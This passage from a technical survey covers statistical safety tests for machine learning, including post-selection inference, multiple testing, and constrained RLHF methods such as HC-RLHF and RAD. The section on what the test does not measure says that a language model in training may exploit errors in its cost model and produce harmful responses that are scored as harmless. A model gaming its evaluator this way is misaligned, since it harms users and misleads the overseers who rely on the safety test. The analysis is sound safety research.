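The noise terms cancel in the covariance, so the copies are independent and the test's estimate has no selection bias. With c = 1, each copy has twice the original variance, as if it contained half the data. Unlike a 50/50 split, this method lets every record contribute to both copies, which is an advantage when only a few records carry the relevant information. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, found that this could increase power substantially in regression.

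The method is hard to use in a Seldonian algorithm because real errors are rarely normal with a known variance. In the applicant example, adding noise to the aptitudes would also leave the same people and résumé scores in both copies, so an unrepresentative sample could still skew the search and the test in the same way.

Conditional inference, which needs no added noise, identifies the data sets that would have led to the same choice, then tests the result by treating the observed data as one draw from that set. Until recently, each selection algorithm needed its own derivation. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) automates the derivation by tracking every decision in the code and the range of data over which that decision stays the same. *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving* (2023) covers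 a compromise in which the search uses only part of the data, and the test uses the rest plus whatever information remains in the first part.

When a test conditions on a choice made with all the data, the amount of information left for it can vary greatly. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, points out that this amount is unspecified, whereas a split reserves a known amount and allows any kind of search. A Seldonian search that uses all the data is likely to leave very little. If it always stops where the forecast bound reaches zero, the estimate of g at that point is nearly fixed in advance and gives little information about the true g.

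*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) gives a more promising method for one type of policy. It looks for a group of people who benefit from a treatment on average. The algorithm starts with everyone and tests whether the average benefit is above a chosen level. If the test fails, the algorithm removes some people from the group and uses their outcomes to decide whom to remove next. It never uses the outcomes of people still in the group to make this decision, so they remain a fresh sample for the next test. The first removal has to rely on prior knowledge or chance.

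The algorithm divides the allowed error among the tests and returns an empty group if none succeeds, which is much like returning NSF. Any machine learning model can guide the cuts, with no stability requirement. The guarantee is valid at any sample size for yes-or-no outcomes, but is asymptotic for treatment effects in randomised experiments. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on simulations and a real survey experiment, the algorithm found substantially better groups than existing methods with comparable guarantees. But the solution has to be a group of people and the constraint has to be on an average within that group, so the method can't certify a regression line or a language model.

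## Ranking candidates by their chance of passing, and testing several

A search that only predicts "pass" or "fail" treats a candidate with an even chance of passing the same as one that is almost certain to pass. It also sends only one candidate to the test, so if that candidate fails, the algorithm returns NSF even if the second-best candidate would have passed.

In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) address both problems for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Their CSPI method (calibrated safe policy improvement) tests one cut-off, and their CSPI-MT method tests several.

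### An estimated chance of passing

Here a policy is safe if its average outcome is at least as good as the baseline's, so g is minus the gain. Write τ̂ for the gain that the search measures on the candidate data, and s for the standard error that the measured gain will have in the safety test, which is σ̂_c/√n_s. CSPI estimates the chance of passing as

P̂ = Φ(τ̂/s − z)

This is the earlier formula for a candidate with a known margin, but it uses the measured gain instead of the true gain. The search then picks the candidate with the largest P̂ · τ̂.

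Suppose δ = 0.05, so z = 1.645, and the search has two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Standard error in the test | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Forecast lower bound on the gain | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Forecast lower bound, doubled width | −0.064 | 0.011 |
| Estimated chance of passing | 64% | 99% |
| Chance times gain | 0.064 | 0.059 |

Without inflation, both forecast bounds are above zero, so the search picks A for its larger gain. The product rule also picks A, but only narrowly. Doubling the interval rules out A and leaves B, which a search for the candidate most likely to pass would also choose.

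Inflating the forecast amounts to setting a minimum for P̂. With an inflation factor k, the search forecasts a pass exactly when P̂ is at least Φ((k − 1)z), which is 50% for k = 1 and 95% for k = 2. Above that minimum, the search compares candidates only by their gain. With k = 1, it will therefore choose a candidate with a P̂ of 51% over one with a P̂ of 99% if the first has a slightly larger gain. With k = 2, it will reject a candidate with a P̂ of 94% even if the gain is enormous.

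The product rule has no such minimum. It maximises the expected gain, counting NSF as a gain of zero, so it suits a user who loses only the opportunity when the test fails. Picking the candidate most likely to pass suits a user who badly wants some improvement but doesn't much care about its size. Applied literally, this rule would choose a policy with a gain of 0.001 and a standard error of 0.0002 over B.

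The product also works when the objective and the constraint differ, as long as the gain is measured against the system that stays in place after NSF. In the applicant example with 4,000 pairs, suppose the existing system has a squared error of 1.5. If the company knew each line's true chance of passing, the product would be largest at a slope of about 0.995, which passes 98% of the time. If the existing system's squared error were only 1.05, the best slope would be about 0.984, with an 87% chance of passing. The company loses less from NSF when the existing system is better, so the product is largest at a slope with a lower chance of passing.

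In practice the company doesn't know the true chances. With the 20/80 split that Cho and colleagues use, the search's standard errors are twice the test's, or 0.10 for A and 0.03 for B. Allowing for this lowers the chances of passing to about 56% for A and 85% for B, before accounting for selection bias. The choice between A and B is also sensitive to small errors. The product rule would switch to B if A's estimated gain fell from 0.10 to 0.096, a change much smaller than the standard error of 0.10. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated chances are too optimistic when there is little candidate data, which is why they test more than one cut-off.

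### Several candidates in one test

CSPI-MT builds and tests its list as follows:

1. Start with the cut-off that has the highest estimated chance of passing.
2. Consider only cut-offs with at least as large an estimated gain, beginning with those whose estimates are most correlated with the starting one's.
3. Add a cut-off if the search still forecasts a pass for every cut-off on the list, after widening the bounds to cover the longer list.
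4. Test the whole list on the safety data, again with widened bounds.
5. Among the cut-offs that pass, return the one with the largest estimated gain on all the data.

The last step uses the safety data a second time. This is harmless because, with probability of about 1 − δ, the bounds hold for every cut-off on the list at once, so the algorithm can choose among the passing cut-offs by any rule. But the list has to be complete before the algorithm first uses the safety data.

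The simplest way to widen the bounds is a Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m candidates at level δ/m. It is valid however the candidates' errors are related, but it is wasteful when they are similar. CSPI-MT instead estimates the covariance of the measured gains and simulates 10,000 sets of normal errors with that covariance. It then finds the number z* for which, in 95% of the sets, no error exceeds z* standard errors. A cut-off passes if its measured gain is more than z* standard errors above zero. (As printed, z* is negative and the formula subtracts it, which would raise the bound instead of lowering it.)

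The table compares the two corrections at δ = 0.05. The joint values are approximate and assume that every pair of candidates has the same correlation. The last column gives the amount of data a candidate needs under Bonferroni for an 80% chance of passing, relative to the amount needed for a single test.

| Candidates tested | Bonferroni | Joint bound, correlation 0.9 | Joint bound, correlation 0.99 | Data needed with Bonferroni |
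|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.08 | 1.79 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 3.29 | 2.37 | 1.89 | 2.8 times |

Cut-offs on the same score tend to have highly correlated errors because the groups they affect are nested. If one cut-off treats 40% of people and another treats 50%, they change treatment for mostly the same people, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.89. Adding neighbouring cut-offs therefore widens the bounds only a little. But neighbours also tend to fail together, so they offer less protection than a more varied list would.

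If the search predicts that even the starting cut-off will fail, no addition can meet the condition in step 3, so CSPI-MT tests just one candidate. This happens when the data are noisiest, which is when a second candidate would be most useful.

### Results on simulated data and job counselling

Cho and colleagues compared their methods with two versions of the 2015 policy algorithm, one using a t test and one using a bound that holds at any sample size. They adapted both to test the difference from the baseline directly. The original algorithm ignores the uncertainty in any estimate of the baseline's performance.

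In one simulation, the treatment helps people with high scores and harms those with low scores, in proportion to the score, and the baseline treats nobody. In another, it helps the top eighth, harms the bottom eighth and does nothing for the rest, and the baseline treats everyone. In both, outcomes vary far more than the treatment effects. Each setting had 500 runs.

At an allowed error of 5%, CSPI and CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the t version of the 2015 method. At the smallest allowed error, 1%, their average gain was at least four times as large. The version with the any-sample-size bound never found an improvement, although at least half of the cut-offs were better than the baseline. This is expected, because with the printed settings it would need about 104,000 safety records to certify even the best policy in the first simulation.

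The job-counselling data come from a French randomised experiment with 33,797 unemployed people. The outcome was whether the person found work within six months. In the test problem, the baseline gives everyone a privately run counselling programme, and the algorithm looks for an age above which people should get the public programme instead. Each run drew 25,000 records with replacement. At the 5% level, the new methods passed about 50% more often than the t version. The "true" gains in this experiment are estimates from the same records.

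To check the error rate, Cho and colleagues simulated 2,000 people for whom the treatment is slightly harmful at every score, so any change from treating nobody is a mistake. Simply choosing the cut-off with the best estimated gain made that mistake more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and the 2015 methods all kept the error rate below the allowed level, for every level from 1% to 20%. The simulation matters because CSPI is quasi-Seldonian, meaning its guarantee is only approximate.

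It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from ranking candidates by P̂, because the new methods also use a better test. They fit a model of the outcomes and subtract its predictions, which removes much of the noise while keeping the estimate unbiased in a randomised experiment. With the simulation's formulas as printed, a perfect outcome model cuts the variance from about 1,400 to 500 for each person whose treatment changes, which has the same effect as nearly tripling the amount of data. A policy that passes half the time with the new test would pass about 25% of the time with the old one, so the better test alone could explain a doubling of the pass rate. None of the comparisons combined the old search with the new test, which would have separated the effect of the test from that of the ranking.

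The comparison between CSPI and CSPI-MT is cleaner because both use the same estimates. Testing several cut-offs helped most in the simulation where most people don't respond to the treatment. In that simulation, every cut-off between the two responsive groups has the same true gain, but changing the treatment of seven eighths of the people makes the estimate 2.6 times as noisy as changing it for one eighth. The product rule can easily pick a noisy cut-off that looks good by luck. CSPI-MT starts with the cut-off most likely to pass, which usually changes the treatment of few people. For problems with a stronger signal, Cho and colleagues recommend plain CSPI because it is lightweight and reliable.

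### Testing candidates in order

If the algorithm tests candidates one at a time in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it needs no correction for multiple testing. This is called fixed-sequence testing. To accept any unsafe candidate, the algorithm must accept the first unsafe one in the order, which passes its test with probability at most δ. The probability of accepting any unsafe candidate is therefore at most δ, however many candidates the algorithm tests.

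The order matters a lot, as the two candidates from the example show. The table assumes that their estimated gains are correct, that their errors are independent, and that the algorithm returns A whenever A passes.

| Procedure | Return rate | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 64% | 0.064 |
| B alone | 99% | 0.059 |
| A and B together, Bonferroni | 99% | 0.080 |
| B first, then A | 99% | 0.085 |
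| A first, then B | 64% | 0.064 |

Testing B, the safer candidate, first returns a solution as often as testing B alone and keeps much of A's extra gain. Testing A first gains nothing, because the algorithm reaches B only after A, the better candidate, has passed. Testing both also protects against a mistake in the search. If A's true gain is zero, A passes only 5% of the time when tested alone, but testing both with a Bonferroni correction still returns B about 95% of the time.

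*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method for choosing a trained model's settings, such as the confidence above which it assigns a label. The method tests whether each setting's error rate exceeds the user's limit, then applies any procedure that keeps the probability of accepting even one bad setting below δ. If the settings have no natural order, the tests can start from several points, with δ divided among them. A more flexible version links the settings in a graph and passes each accepted setting's share of δ to its neighbours.

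In a simulation with 1,000 settings, 5,000 records and δ = 0.1, fixed-sequence testing certified a setting at an error limit of 0.15, but Bonferroni certified none. Both certified the same setting at a limit of 0.2, and neither certified any at 0.1. In an image-labelling task with about 1,000 thresholds and 4,000 images, Bonferroni had a surprisingly small effect, reducing the median number of labels per image from six to five.

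When the user doesn't know a good order, Angelopoulos and colleagues learn one from a separate part of the data, a method they call split fixed-sequence testing. A Seldonian algorithm already has such a part, the candidate data. In the applicant example, the company could use it to find the line with the smallest measured gap, then list lines from there towards the least-squares line, lowering the slope by 0.001 each time. It would test them in that order at the full δ and return the last one that passes.

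The next table applies this idea to the earlier calculation for a 20/80 split. The rows for a single candidate repeat the earlier figures.

| Method | Return rate, 10,000 applicants | Squared error | Return rate, 100,000 applicants | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, inflation factor 1 | 49% | 0.95 | 50% | 0.92 |
| One candidate, inflation factor 2 | 73% | 0.99 | 81% | 0.93 |
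| One candidate, inflation factor 3 | 75% | 1.00 | 96% | 0.94 |
| Lines tested in order | 75% | 0.95 | over 99% | 0.92 |

The ordered test matches the highest return rate and the lowest squared error at the same time. A search for a single candidate has to set the margin before the safety data are used, but the ordered test uses those data to determine how far along the list to go. The drawback is that the returned line has a smaller margin. With 100,000 applicants, the line is unsafe in about 2.5% of draws, whereas a search with an inflation factor of 2 almost never returns an unsafe line. Both rates are within δ = 0.05.

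The applicant example is unusually favourable because the lines share nearly all their errors and their gaps change smoothly along the list. If ten candidates instead have independent errors and each has a 90% chance of passing, the algorithm returns something 90% of the time but reaches the end of the list only 35% of the time. Including unnecessary candidates therefore makes the algorithm more likely to stop early.

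*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by shortening the list. Its algorithm uses one part of the data to find the candidates on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other candidate beats on every measure, and drops the rest. It sorts the remaining candidates by how strongly the same data suggest they are safe, then tests them in that order on the other part of the data. Among those that pass, it returns the one that does best on the user's remaining objective.

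One experiment used Pareto Testing to speed up BERT, a language model, on five text-classification tasks. Each of the 6,480 configurations sets how readily the model drops words, skips attention heads and stops before its last layer. The accuracy lost had to stay within a limit with 90% probability. On every task and at every limit, Pareto Testing found configurations that needed less computation than those found by ordinary split fixed-sequence testing. The ordinary method sorts by safety alone, so its list can include many configurations that need more computation than others with about the same accuracy. Choosing the configuration that needed the least computation among those that met the limit on the data, with no valid test, broke the limit more often than the permitted 10%.

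The same paper also covers problems with several constraints. A candidate passes only if it passes a separate test for each constraint, with every test run at the full level δ. An unsafe candidate violates at least one constraint, and its chance of passing the test for that constraint is at most δ. The user therefore has to correct for the number of candidates but not for the number of constraints.

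Ordered testing works especially well when the user can request labels as needed. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) use it in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* to decide when a cheap language model can replace an expensive one. The cheap model handles records on which its confidence is above a threshold. Their method, BARGAIN, tries thresholds from high to low, collects enough of the expensive model's answers to judge each one, and stops when a threshold appears to miss the accuracy target. Across eight data sets, BARGAIN reduced the use of the expensive model by up to 86% more than the previous best method. Ordering doesn't account for all of that improvement, because BARGAIN also used tighter bounds.

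### Choosing among plans by projected coverage

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the product of value and chance of passing to plan many tests at once. It studies models that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. For each group of cases, such as each tool that an AI agent can call, the user wants a separate guarantee that at most 10% of the answers are wrong. A small group may have too few records to pass, so the designer has to decide which groups, if any, to merge.

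For each merged group, let q be the share of all cases the model would answer, r the estimated error rate and N the number of records for the test. With J merged groups, the plan's score is the sum over groups of

q · π(Nq, r, δ/J)

where π is the probability that the group passes, from the exact binomial distribution. The total is the projected coverage, or the share of all cases that the plan should manage to certify. The formula treats the number of records in each group as if it always equalled its average, which can be too optimistic. In one small example, a group needs 29 records and gets 29 on average, so it often falls short. Its projected coverage is 0.50 and its true expected coverage 0.28.

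If the planner knew the true error rates, choosing the plan with the highest score would raise coverage by an average of 15.7 percentage points over making the groups equally large. With estimated rates, it raised coverage by only 0.5 points. The difference is partly due to selection bias, but noisy thresholds and a wrong ordering of the groups also contribute.

Priye and colleagues recovered some of the loss by splitting the planning data again. They used one half to produce eight plans, five of them random, and the other half to choose among them. The final test used separate data. Average coverage was 6.0 points higher than with equally large groups, but the median improvement was only 0.15 points, so most of the benefit came from a minority of cases. Compared with an average random plan, the mean improvement was 2.1 points and the median was zero.

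In a further experiment with a fixed set of plans, choosing among them on separate data, rather than the data that had produced them, added 4.8 points. Including the three carefully designed plans alongside the five random ones added 0.3 points. For a Seldonian search, this suggests setting aside part of the candidate data to choose among a few finalists. That leaves less data for finding the finalists, so it may not help when candidate data are scarce.

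### When several tests beat one

Extra tests help if the added candidates have a real chance of passing when the favourite fails. Suppose the favourite would pass a single test 80% of the time. The table shows the chance that at least one candidate passes when the tests use a Bonferroni correction.

| Candidates tested | The others have no chance | The others are as good, with independent errors |
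|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% |
| 5 | 56% | 98% |
| 10 | 46% | over 99% |
| 100 | 21% | over 99% |

The middle column also applies if the others are exact copies of the favourite, since they pass or fail with it. A joint bound removes most of the penalty for testing near-copies. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99 and all the candidates are equally good, the chance stays at about 80% however many the algorithm tests. But a joint bound helps little with hopeless candidates whose errors are unrelated, because each one adds another opportunity for a false pass.

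Testing a long list is therefore a poor idea unless the search has already removed the weak candidates. *SNPL* describes the same problem for large sets of policies, where multiple testing often has too little power. Running one test also makes sense when one candidate is clearly the most likely to pass. Candidate B passes 99% of the time when tested alone, so a second candidate can hardly raise the return rate and is worth adding only for its larger gain.

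Running a few extra tests increases the amount of data needed much less than having a thin margin does. Priye and colleagues calculate how many records a group needs for an 80% chance of showing that its error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 records, and each of fifty groups under a Bonferroni correction needs 450. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. A user who can test a second candidate should usually pick one with a comfortable margin, even if its expected performance is a little worse.

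The correction also widens Hoeffding's bound proportionally less than the t bound. At δ = 0.05, testing ten candidates instead of one widens Hoeffding's bound by a third and the t bound by 57%.

The user doesn't have to divide the allowance equally either. In the example with A and B, B passes easily even with a strict test, so the user can give A 4% and B 1%. This raises the expected gain from 0.080 to 0.083, with a return rate of 98%. Priye and colleagues found that dividing the allowance unequally raised coverage by 3.8 points on average when they knew the true error rates. When they estimated the rates from a single planning sample, it added 1.1 points and helped in 68% of cases. The user has to fix the shares, like the list itself, before seeing the safety data.

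## Pessimistic constraints in language model training

Designers can rarely test many candidate large language models, because each one usually needs its own training run. Training uses a small batch of responses at a time, so the search can't use all the candidate data to predict the test result for every θ it considers. In HC-RLHF (high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), Chittepu and colleagues train a single model under a much stricter constraint than the safety test's, and then test it once.

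### How preferences become a constraint

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A scoring model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores.

A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two conflict when, for example, a user asks for help with a crime. HC-RLHF builds on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements of which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model r, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model C. Each model assigns a number to a prompt x and a response y. The cost model predicts people's choices with the formula

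Pr(people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y₂) − C(x, y₁)))

If the cost of y₁ is 2 higher than the cost of y₂, the model predicts that people will call y₁ the more harmful response 88% of the time.

Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. A penalty for moving away from the starting model helps preserve the quality of the text. A limit on the cost of every possible response would be safer, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so many methods limit only the average. HC-RLHF does too. Its constraint function is

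g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ

where τ is a threshold of zero or less that the user sets.

For the safety test, the candidate model generates responses to 4,000 held-out prompts. The cost model scores them, and the algorithm computes a t bound on the average cost with δ = 0.1. Since the candidate generates its own responses, the test doesn't need the importance weights that make tests of other policies so noisy. (The printed algorithm leaves τ out of the test. This makes no difference at τ = 0 but would make the test too lenient at a negative threshold.)

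### A margin that depends on the batch size

During training, HC-RLHF requires

mean cost + K(δ) · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

with

K(δ) = ρ₁ · t(1 − δ, B − 1)/√B + ρ₂ · t(1 − δ, n_s − 1)/√n_s

where B is the batch size. Chittepu and colleagues found that ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 2 gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness. The second term is then the familiar doubled interval. The first term is an extra allowance for the small number of responses available at each training step.

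Each of the four GPUs used for training handled 16 prompts at a time, with two responses per prompt, for a total of B = 128 responses. With this B, the first term is 0.455 and the second is only 0.041. The test adds only 0.020 standard deviations to the mean, so the margin used in training is about 24 times as wide as the test's half-width.

The exact multiple depends on which responses count as the batch. The formula might use the 32 responses on one GPU. Training also estimates the mean and standard deviation from a larger store of the latest 256 costs on each GPU, or 1,024 in total. The table gives K(δ) for these cases and for a hypothetical version that uses one experiment's full training set of 72,000 examples.

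| Value used for B | First term | Second term | K(δ) | Multiple of the test's half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one GPU) | 0.926 | 0.041 | 0.97 | 48 |
| 128 (four GPUs) | 0.455 | 0.041 | 0.50 | 24 |
| 1,024 (stored costs) | 0.160 | 0.041 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 72,000 (whole training set) | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.06 | 3 |

If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and τ = 0, training with B = 128 aims for an average cost of about −5, but a model with an average cost of −0.4 would pass the test 90% of the time.

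The batch term is hard to justify as a measure of uncertainty. The average cost of one batch is noisy, but much of that noise averages out over many training steps. The uncertainty about the final model's safety depends mostly on how much data the whole run used. Yet using eight GPUs instead of four would raise B to 256 and lower K(δ) from 0.50 to 0.36, even with the same data and safety test.

The simple calculation used earlier for a search that stops at its limit gives a 99% chance of passing with an inflation factor of 3 and 72,000 training examples. It ignores selection bias, which could be large for a model with billions of parameters, and it assumes that training meets its constraint exactly. Some extra margin is therefore sensible, but the formula does not justify making it eight times as large.

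### How the spread of costs affects training

HC-RLHF handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the same kind of adjustable price that the Seldonian Toolkit uses. Writing r̃ for the reward after the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training looks for

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[r̃] − λ(mean cost + K · s − τ)

where s is the standard deviation of cost and K is short for K(δ).

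Training updates θ with REINFORCE, a method that raises the probability of responses with good scores and lowers the probability of those with bad ones. HC-RLHF generates two responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the other's, which makes the updates less noisy. The mean cost enters a response's score simply as −λC. The standard deviation is less simple because it belongs to the whole set of responses. Differentiating it gives each response the score

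r̃ − λ [ C + K · (C² − 2μC)/(2s) ]

where μ is the mean cost. Since C² − 2μC = (C − μ)² − μ², and μ² is the same for every response, the last term penalises the squared distance from the average. The table shows the effect for K = 0.5 and λ = 1, with everything measured in standard deviations and compared with a response of average cost.

| Cost of the response | Penalty for the mean only | Penalty including the spread |
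|---|---|---|
| 2 above average | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 above average | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| 1 below average | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 below average | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 below average | −3.00 | −0.75 |

The spread term increases the penalty for harmful outliers, as intended. But it also reduces the credit for unusually harmless responses, because they increase the standard deviation too. If a response's cost is already more than 1/K standard deviations below the average (2 standard deviations here), lowering it further makes the score worse. This probably matters little in practice, because if most responses are harmless and a few are very harmful, hardly any will lie that far below the average.

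The large K has the useful side effect of discouraging rare, very harmful responses that the safety test alone would let through. Suppose 98% of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and 2% have a cost of 200. The average is −5.8 and the standard deviation is about 29, so with 4,000 prompts the upper bound is typically about −5.2 and the model passes at τ = 0. With K = 0.5, the training constraint is about +9, so training would keep pushing the model away from the harmful responses.

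### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee with Qwen2-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 30 trials at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, each with 1,000 training examples resampled from a larger set. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set.

With no failures in thirty trials, the true unsafe-return rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the permitted 10%, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. By the same calculation, the return rate is probably at least 90.5%.

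The perfect record is unsurprising, because a candidate that meets the training constraint with K = 0.5 lies about 31 standard errors inside the test's limit and has practically no chance of being rejected. The trials suggest that the pessimistic constraint produces safe candidates, but they don't show how well the test catches unsafe ones, because none were tested.

A second experiment used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one trial at each. HC-RLHF's model was safe in every trial, while Safe RLHF's was unsafe only at −9 and −12. This fits the theory, because a search with no margin ends up on the wrong side of its limit about half the time when the limit constrains the search. But the two methods differed in only two trials, and both differences would favour HC-RLHF a quarter of the time even if the methods were equally likely to fail. It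 is also unclear whether Chittepu and colleagues retrained Safe RLHF for each threshold or trained it once at its usual threshold of zero. If they trained it once, its failures at −9 and −12 would be unsurprising.

The result also shows that τ = 0 is an easy threshold, at least for Llama, since even Safe RLHF met it. Thirty trials at τ = −12 would have been a harder check than thirty at τ = 0.

Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, to judge the quality of the responses. It compared responses to 100 new prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall verdict on responses to a separate set of prompts about topics such as crime, insults and privacy.

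| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Tie | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, overall on safety topics | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall on safety topics | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. If the two methods were equally good, a helpfulness gap as large as either of these would occur less than 1% of the time. Harmlessness gaps as large as those observed would occur about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. These figures don't account for differences between training runs, because the judge saw the output of only one model per method.

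The trained reward model also scored HC-RLHF's response higher in 70% of the Llama comparisons and 92% of the Qwen2.5-3B comparisons where the cost model classified both responses as safe.

It is odd that a stricter safety constraint should make a model more helpful, because tightening a constraint removes options and so can't raise the best achievable value of the training objective. Something else must have helped, and the training algorithm is a likely candidate. HC-RLHF uses REINFORCE, which doesn't need a critic (a second network that predicts scores during training). *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, describes Safe RLHF runs that did train a critic.

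No experiment isolates the effect of the inflated constraint, so it is not known how much the wide margin raises the return rate or how much it reduces helpfulness. A clean comparison would use the same training algorithm to train models with K = 0, with K equal to twice the test's half-width, and with the full K, then apply the same test to each.

### What the test doesn't measure

The safety test bounds the average output of the cost model. How well this bound reflects real harm depends on how closely the cost model matches people's judgements of the new responses, which Chittepu and colleagues don't check directly. The GPT-4o-mini comparisons are a partial external check, but they only rank two models and don't measure how many responses are harmful.

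One difficulty is that the cost model has no natural zero, because its training formula uses only differences in cost between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the cost of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so the comparisons don't determine whether a harmless response should have a cost of −5 or +5. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training objective that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so a threshold of zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm.

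In the 2026 follow-up, the language model had an average cost of about zero before any safety training, and the cost model classified 55% of its responses as safe. So a model can be at the threshold of τ = 0 while 45% of its responses are classified as harmful.

This problem comes partly from constraining the average cost, and the user can easily fix that by instead constraining the share of responses whose cost is above some level. In the 2025 experiments, the cost model classified about 98% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. With 4,000 test prompts, a t bound on the harmful share would be about 2.3%, so the same models could easily pass a test with a limit of 5%. REINFORCE can also train on this constraint because it needs only a score for each response, not a smooth cost.

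*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains its cost model on labels of "harmful" and "harmless" instead of comparisons, which gives the cost the zero point it was missing. The model's labels match human safety judgements about 92% of the time, which still leaves a lot of room for error when harm is rare. If a cost model labels 2% of responses harmful but its labels differ from people's judgements on 8% of responses, people could judge up to 10% harmful.

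The agreement may also be worse for the responses that the language model learns to produce. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a scoring model can be accurate on its training data and wrong about these responses. Training moves the language model towards responses that were rare in the original data, and it may learn to produce ones that the scoring model mistakenly scores highly.

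Held-out prompts don't protect against training that exploits errors in the cost model, because HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and testing. If training produces a style of harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless, the test will score it as harmless too. Bastani and colleagues showed the same kind of failure with separately trained evaluation models, and using one model for both can only make it more likely. More test prompts would narrow the bound but wouldn't remove the cost model's error.

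The test would be stronger if people labelled the candidate's responses. The search could still use the cost model, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate was chosen. Suppose the user wants to show at δ = 0.1 that people would call fewer than 5% of responses harmful. With 300 labelled responses, the exact binomial test allows at most nine harmful ones. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass about 92% of the time. Training uses tens of thousands of comparisons, so 300 more labels is a small addition. However, people also make mistakes, and testing for rarer harms would take many more labels.

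### Limiting the worst responses

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues object to expected-cost constraints, including HC-RLHF's, because an average can hide rare catastrophic responses. Their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), sorts the costs of the new model and a reference model from lowest to highest and compares them at every quantile, for example the median with the median and the worst tenth with the worst tenth. Ideally, the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

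The constraint that RAD actually imposes is weaker. Write Q_new(q) and Q_ref(q) for the two models' costs at quantile q. Training requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where w(q) sets how much each quantile matters and κ is the required improvement. Quantiles where the new model is worse count as zero, so a large improvement in ordinary responses can satisfy the constraint even if the worst responses get worse. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles reduces this danger. One version, called CVaR, uses only the worst 10% of costs.

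The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs per method. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR version. Five of the seven RAD versions did better than Safe RLHF, but the version with equal weights scored 92%, and one that concentrates on a single quantile scored 88%.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of prompts that are designed to draw out harmful responses and weren't used in training. GPT-4o-mini again judged the responses, so this test didn't rely on the cost model. The CVaR version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst responses did better, winning 28% and losing 20%. The version with equal weights won 38% and lost 40%. Weighting the worst responses more heavily therefore seems to help with unfamiliar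 prompts, though the differences are small and vary between runs.

RAD has no held-out safety test and never returns NSF, so it doesn't guarantee safety at a chosen δ. It could serve as the search step of a Seldonian algorithm, followed by a test of a measure such as the share of responses above a cost limit. The follow-up compares RAD only with Safe RLHF and the untreated model, so it doesn't show whether RAD's candidates would pass such a test more often than HC-RLHF's.

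Nobody seems to have published a trial of HC-RLHF on a model with more than 3 billion parameters, and some recent work on related constraints uses much smaller models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an expected-cost constraint on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, using a single consumer graphics card. A published cost model with 7 billion parameters, 100 times as many, scores the responses. Results at this scale could be too optimistic, because a language model that is larger than its cost model may be better at producing responses that the cost model scores incorrectly.

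### Improving a policy from preferences alone

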